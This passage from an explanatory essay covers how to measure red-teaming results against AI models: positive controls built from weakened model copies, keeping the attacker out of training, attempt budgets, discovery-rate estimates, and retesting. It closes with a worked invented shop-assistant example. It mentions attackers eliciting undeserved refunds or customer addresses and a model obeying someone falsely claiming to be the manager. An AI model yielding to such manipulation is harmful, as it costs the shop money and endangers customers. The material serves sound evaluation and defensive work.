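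A control can also show how much one run misses. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) compares AI agents that look for security holes in computer systems that contain known vulnerabilities. No set-up reported every known vulnerability in a single run, and combining three runs nearly doubled the share that one set-up found. Repeated runs can be cheap. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* puts the cost of a run at about that of an earlier system, which was $0.30 to $0.60, and suggests that organisations run 100 trials and publish confidence intervals.

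A control is misleading if its weaknesses are too easy to find. A copy of the model with no refusal training might obey plain requests, so even an unskilled attacker could have a high success rate. The tester should also send the copy the same requests without an attack, and count only the additional successes that the attack produces. A harder test would use a copy that keeps most of its refusals and has one planted weakness that the people running the attacker don't know about.

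### An attacker kept out of the target's training

A low attack success rate is stronger evidence if the target model hasn't trained on attacks from the same attacker. Clymer and colleagues therefore don't allow the developer to train on red-team queries, except to patch jailbreaks as it would after release. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train and to test GPT-5.6, which wouldn't meet this requirement.

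Separation can fail even when everyone follows the rule. Two attackers built from the same model, or trained on the same published jailbreaks, may miss the same faults. Patching also reduces independence, because each repair tailors the safeguards to the attacker that found the fault. FAR.AI gave developers an unredacted report so that they could improve their models, which is good for security but makes the same attacks less useful in a later test.

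Kaur recommends that developers publish success rates on attack families they withheld from development. Testers can go further by using the old attacker only to find faults and commissioning a new one for the final test.

### A budget tied to the threat model

A test with a stated budget supports a claim about attackers limited to that budget. For the shop, a reasonable budget is the number of messages a customer can send before the system locks the account, times the number of accounts one person could open. The test should also let the attacker model see and change the same things as such a customer.

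Time is a poor measure of an attacker model's effort, because the model can send thousands of messages in an hour. Query counts and money spent are easier to compare, but neither measures skill. Hours can also mislead for human red-teamers. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort of Anthropic's red-teamers partly from the hours they reported, and caution that people may have overstated them. Overstated hours make safeguards look stronger, because each jailbreak seems to have taken longer to find.

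An attempt budget based on one attacker can also be too small when many attackers share what they learn. If a thousand customers each try ten messages and post their results on a forum, the shop faces something closer to one attacker with 10,000 attempts.

### New findings against effort

A curve of discoveries shows whether testing was still productive when it stopped. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the share of goals broken against the number of strategies tried, using a method from medical statistics called the Kaplan–Meier estimator. If *n*ⱼ goals are still under test when the attacker tries strategy *j*, and *d*ⱼ of them break, the estimated share that survives *s* strategies is

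(1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₛ/*n*ₛ)

This lets the tester include goals on which testing ended early without counting them as permanently safe.

A second measure is Good's estimate of the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind of failure, which is based on the kinds seen only once. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies this estimate to software releases and stresses that it describes users' risk only if the reports come from real users, not from a machine.

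The estimate they call an upper bound is one only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 user encounters, it was at least as high as the true risk in 53% of samples. A deployer who needs a limit that holds with 95% confidence should use one designed for that, such as Li and colleagues'.

An attacker that learns can also make such estimates unreliable. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, explains that they assume the chance of finding each fault stays roughly constant. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests measuring the estimate's error during testing by comparing predictions with later results. Suppose the 25 successes in the invented report were of eight kinds, four of them seen only once. The estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is 4/5,000, so another 5,000 attempts should reveal at most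 about four new kinds. If they revealed nine, the firm would have reason to distrust the estimate and continue testing.

The firm should choose its stopping rule before testing begins, for example to stop when the 95% upper limit on the chance of finding a new kind of failure falls below one in 1,000, or when the budget runs out. The report should state which happened. Even if the attacker model stops finding new kinds of failure, the target may still have weaknesses that the attacker can't find.

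### Retesting after changes

Retesting shows whether a red-team result still applies to the system in use. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, calls for a new certification after any change to a deployment's model, prompt, resources or rules. The same procedure can be used to test a new deployment, but results from the earlier one can't be assumed to hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system can pass at release and fail after a model upgrade.

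The easiest way to retest is to repeat old attacks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends searching for new failures, then turning selected successful attacks into permanent tests. These tests confirm only that old faults haven't returned, so a major change also needs a new search.

Repairs count as changes too. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas say that some defects hide others until someone fixes them, so they claim their estimate is valid only for the software's current state. An attack can also leave altered data behind and affect the next run, so Zhou and colleagues restore their online shop from a saved copy between tests.

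### The invented report with a positive control

The firm in the invented report now adds a control by running the same attacker, again with ten attempts per goal, against a deliberately weakened copy of the target. The attacker succeeds on 300 of the 500 goals, compared with 20 against the original. If those 20 are among the 300, the attacker succeeded against both versions on 20 goals, against only the weakened copy on 280, and against neither on 200.

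| Goals | Achieved against the original | Not achieved against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved against the weakened copy | 20 | 280 |
| Not achieved against the weakened copy | 0 | 200 |

Before the control, the 480 failures could have meant that the target resisted or that the test couldn't have succeeded. The control makes the second explanation much less likely for 280 of them, but not for the other 200, where the attacker failed even against the weak copy. The more informative success rate is therefore 20 out of 300, or 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 10%. This is higher than the original 4% because it leaves out goals that may have been beyond this attacker.

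The control also makes the judge easier to check. If only ten of the 5,000 attempts on the original model really succeeded, a random sample of 500 replies would contain about one success. If a fifth of attempts on the weakened copy succeed, a sample of the same size would contain about 100, enough to estimate the share of successes the judge recognises to within about ten percentage points. The judge may still miss a larger share of successes on the original, whose replies could be less explicit.

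One campaign against one weakened copy is still only one trial of the attacker. Suppose the firm counts a campaign as successful if it achieves more than 50 goals. One success in one campaign shows, at 95% confidence, only that the attacker's success rate against such copies is above 5%. Ten successes in ten independent campaigns would raise that lower bound to 74%. If campaigns also succeed against safe systems at most 10% of the time, Kaur's discrimination formula implies that a failed campaign would multiply the odds that the target is safe by at least 3.5.

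The control gives no information about strategies the attacker never uses. An attacker that never claimed authority could score 300 against the copy and 20 against the original even if both would obey anyone who claimed to be the shop's manager. Running the attacker against a second copy with only that weakness would show that it misses this strategy, but someone would first have to think of the weakness.

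### What the shop could claim

The shop could use the completed report to defend the narrow claim that, with ten attempts per goal, this attacker failed against the model on about 93% of the goals it could achieve against a weakened copy. The claim holds only if people have checked the judge's verdicts, and only for the version and settings the firm tested.

The shop would have to repeat both tests on the finished assistant, with its own goals, tools and instructions, before claiming anything about it. Even if the shop can't retrain the model, it could weaken a copy of the assistant by removing the filters and safety instructions. Suppose the results were the same, and the shop expects 200 customers a month to try for an undeserved refund, with up to ten messages each. A success rate of 6.7% would mean about 13 such refunds a month, and the upper limit of 10% would mean 20. If the software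 caps each refund at $20, the shop could argue that it would lose no more than about $400 a month to customers no more capable than the attacker.

The same rate would be unacceptable for addresses, since one disclosure could put someone in danger. Here the shop needs software that lets the assistant read only the signed-in customer's record, which is the kind of engineering decision Feakins and colleagues have in mind. The main evidence would then be a test of those permissions, and the attacker's failures would be secondary.

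The refund claim also needs a response plan, because real customers may be more inventive than the attacker. Staff could audit all refunds each month. If they found more than 20 undeserved ones, they would take over refunds from the assistant until the shop had found the cause and retested the assistant.
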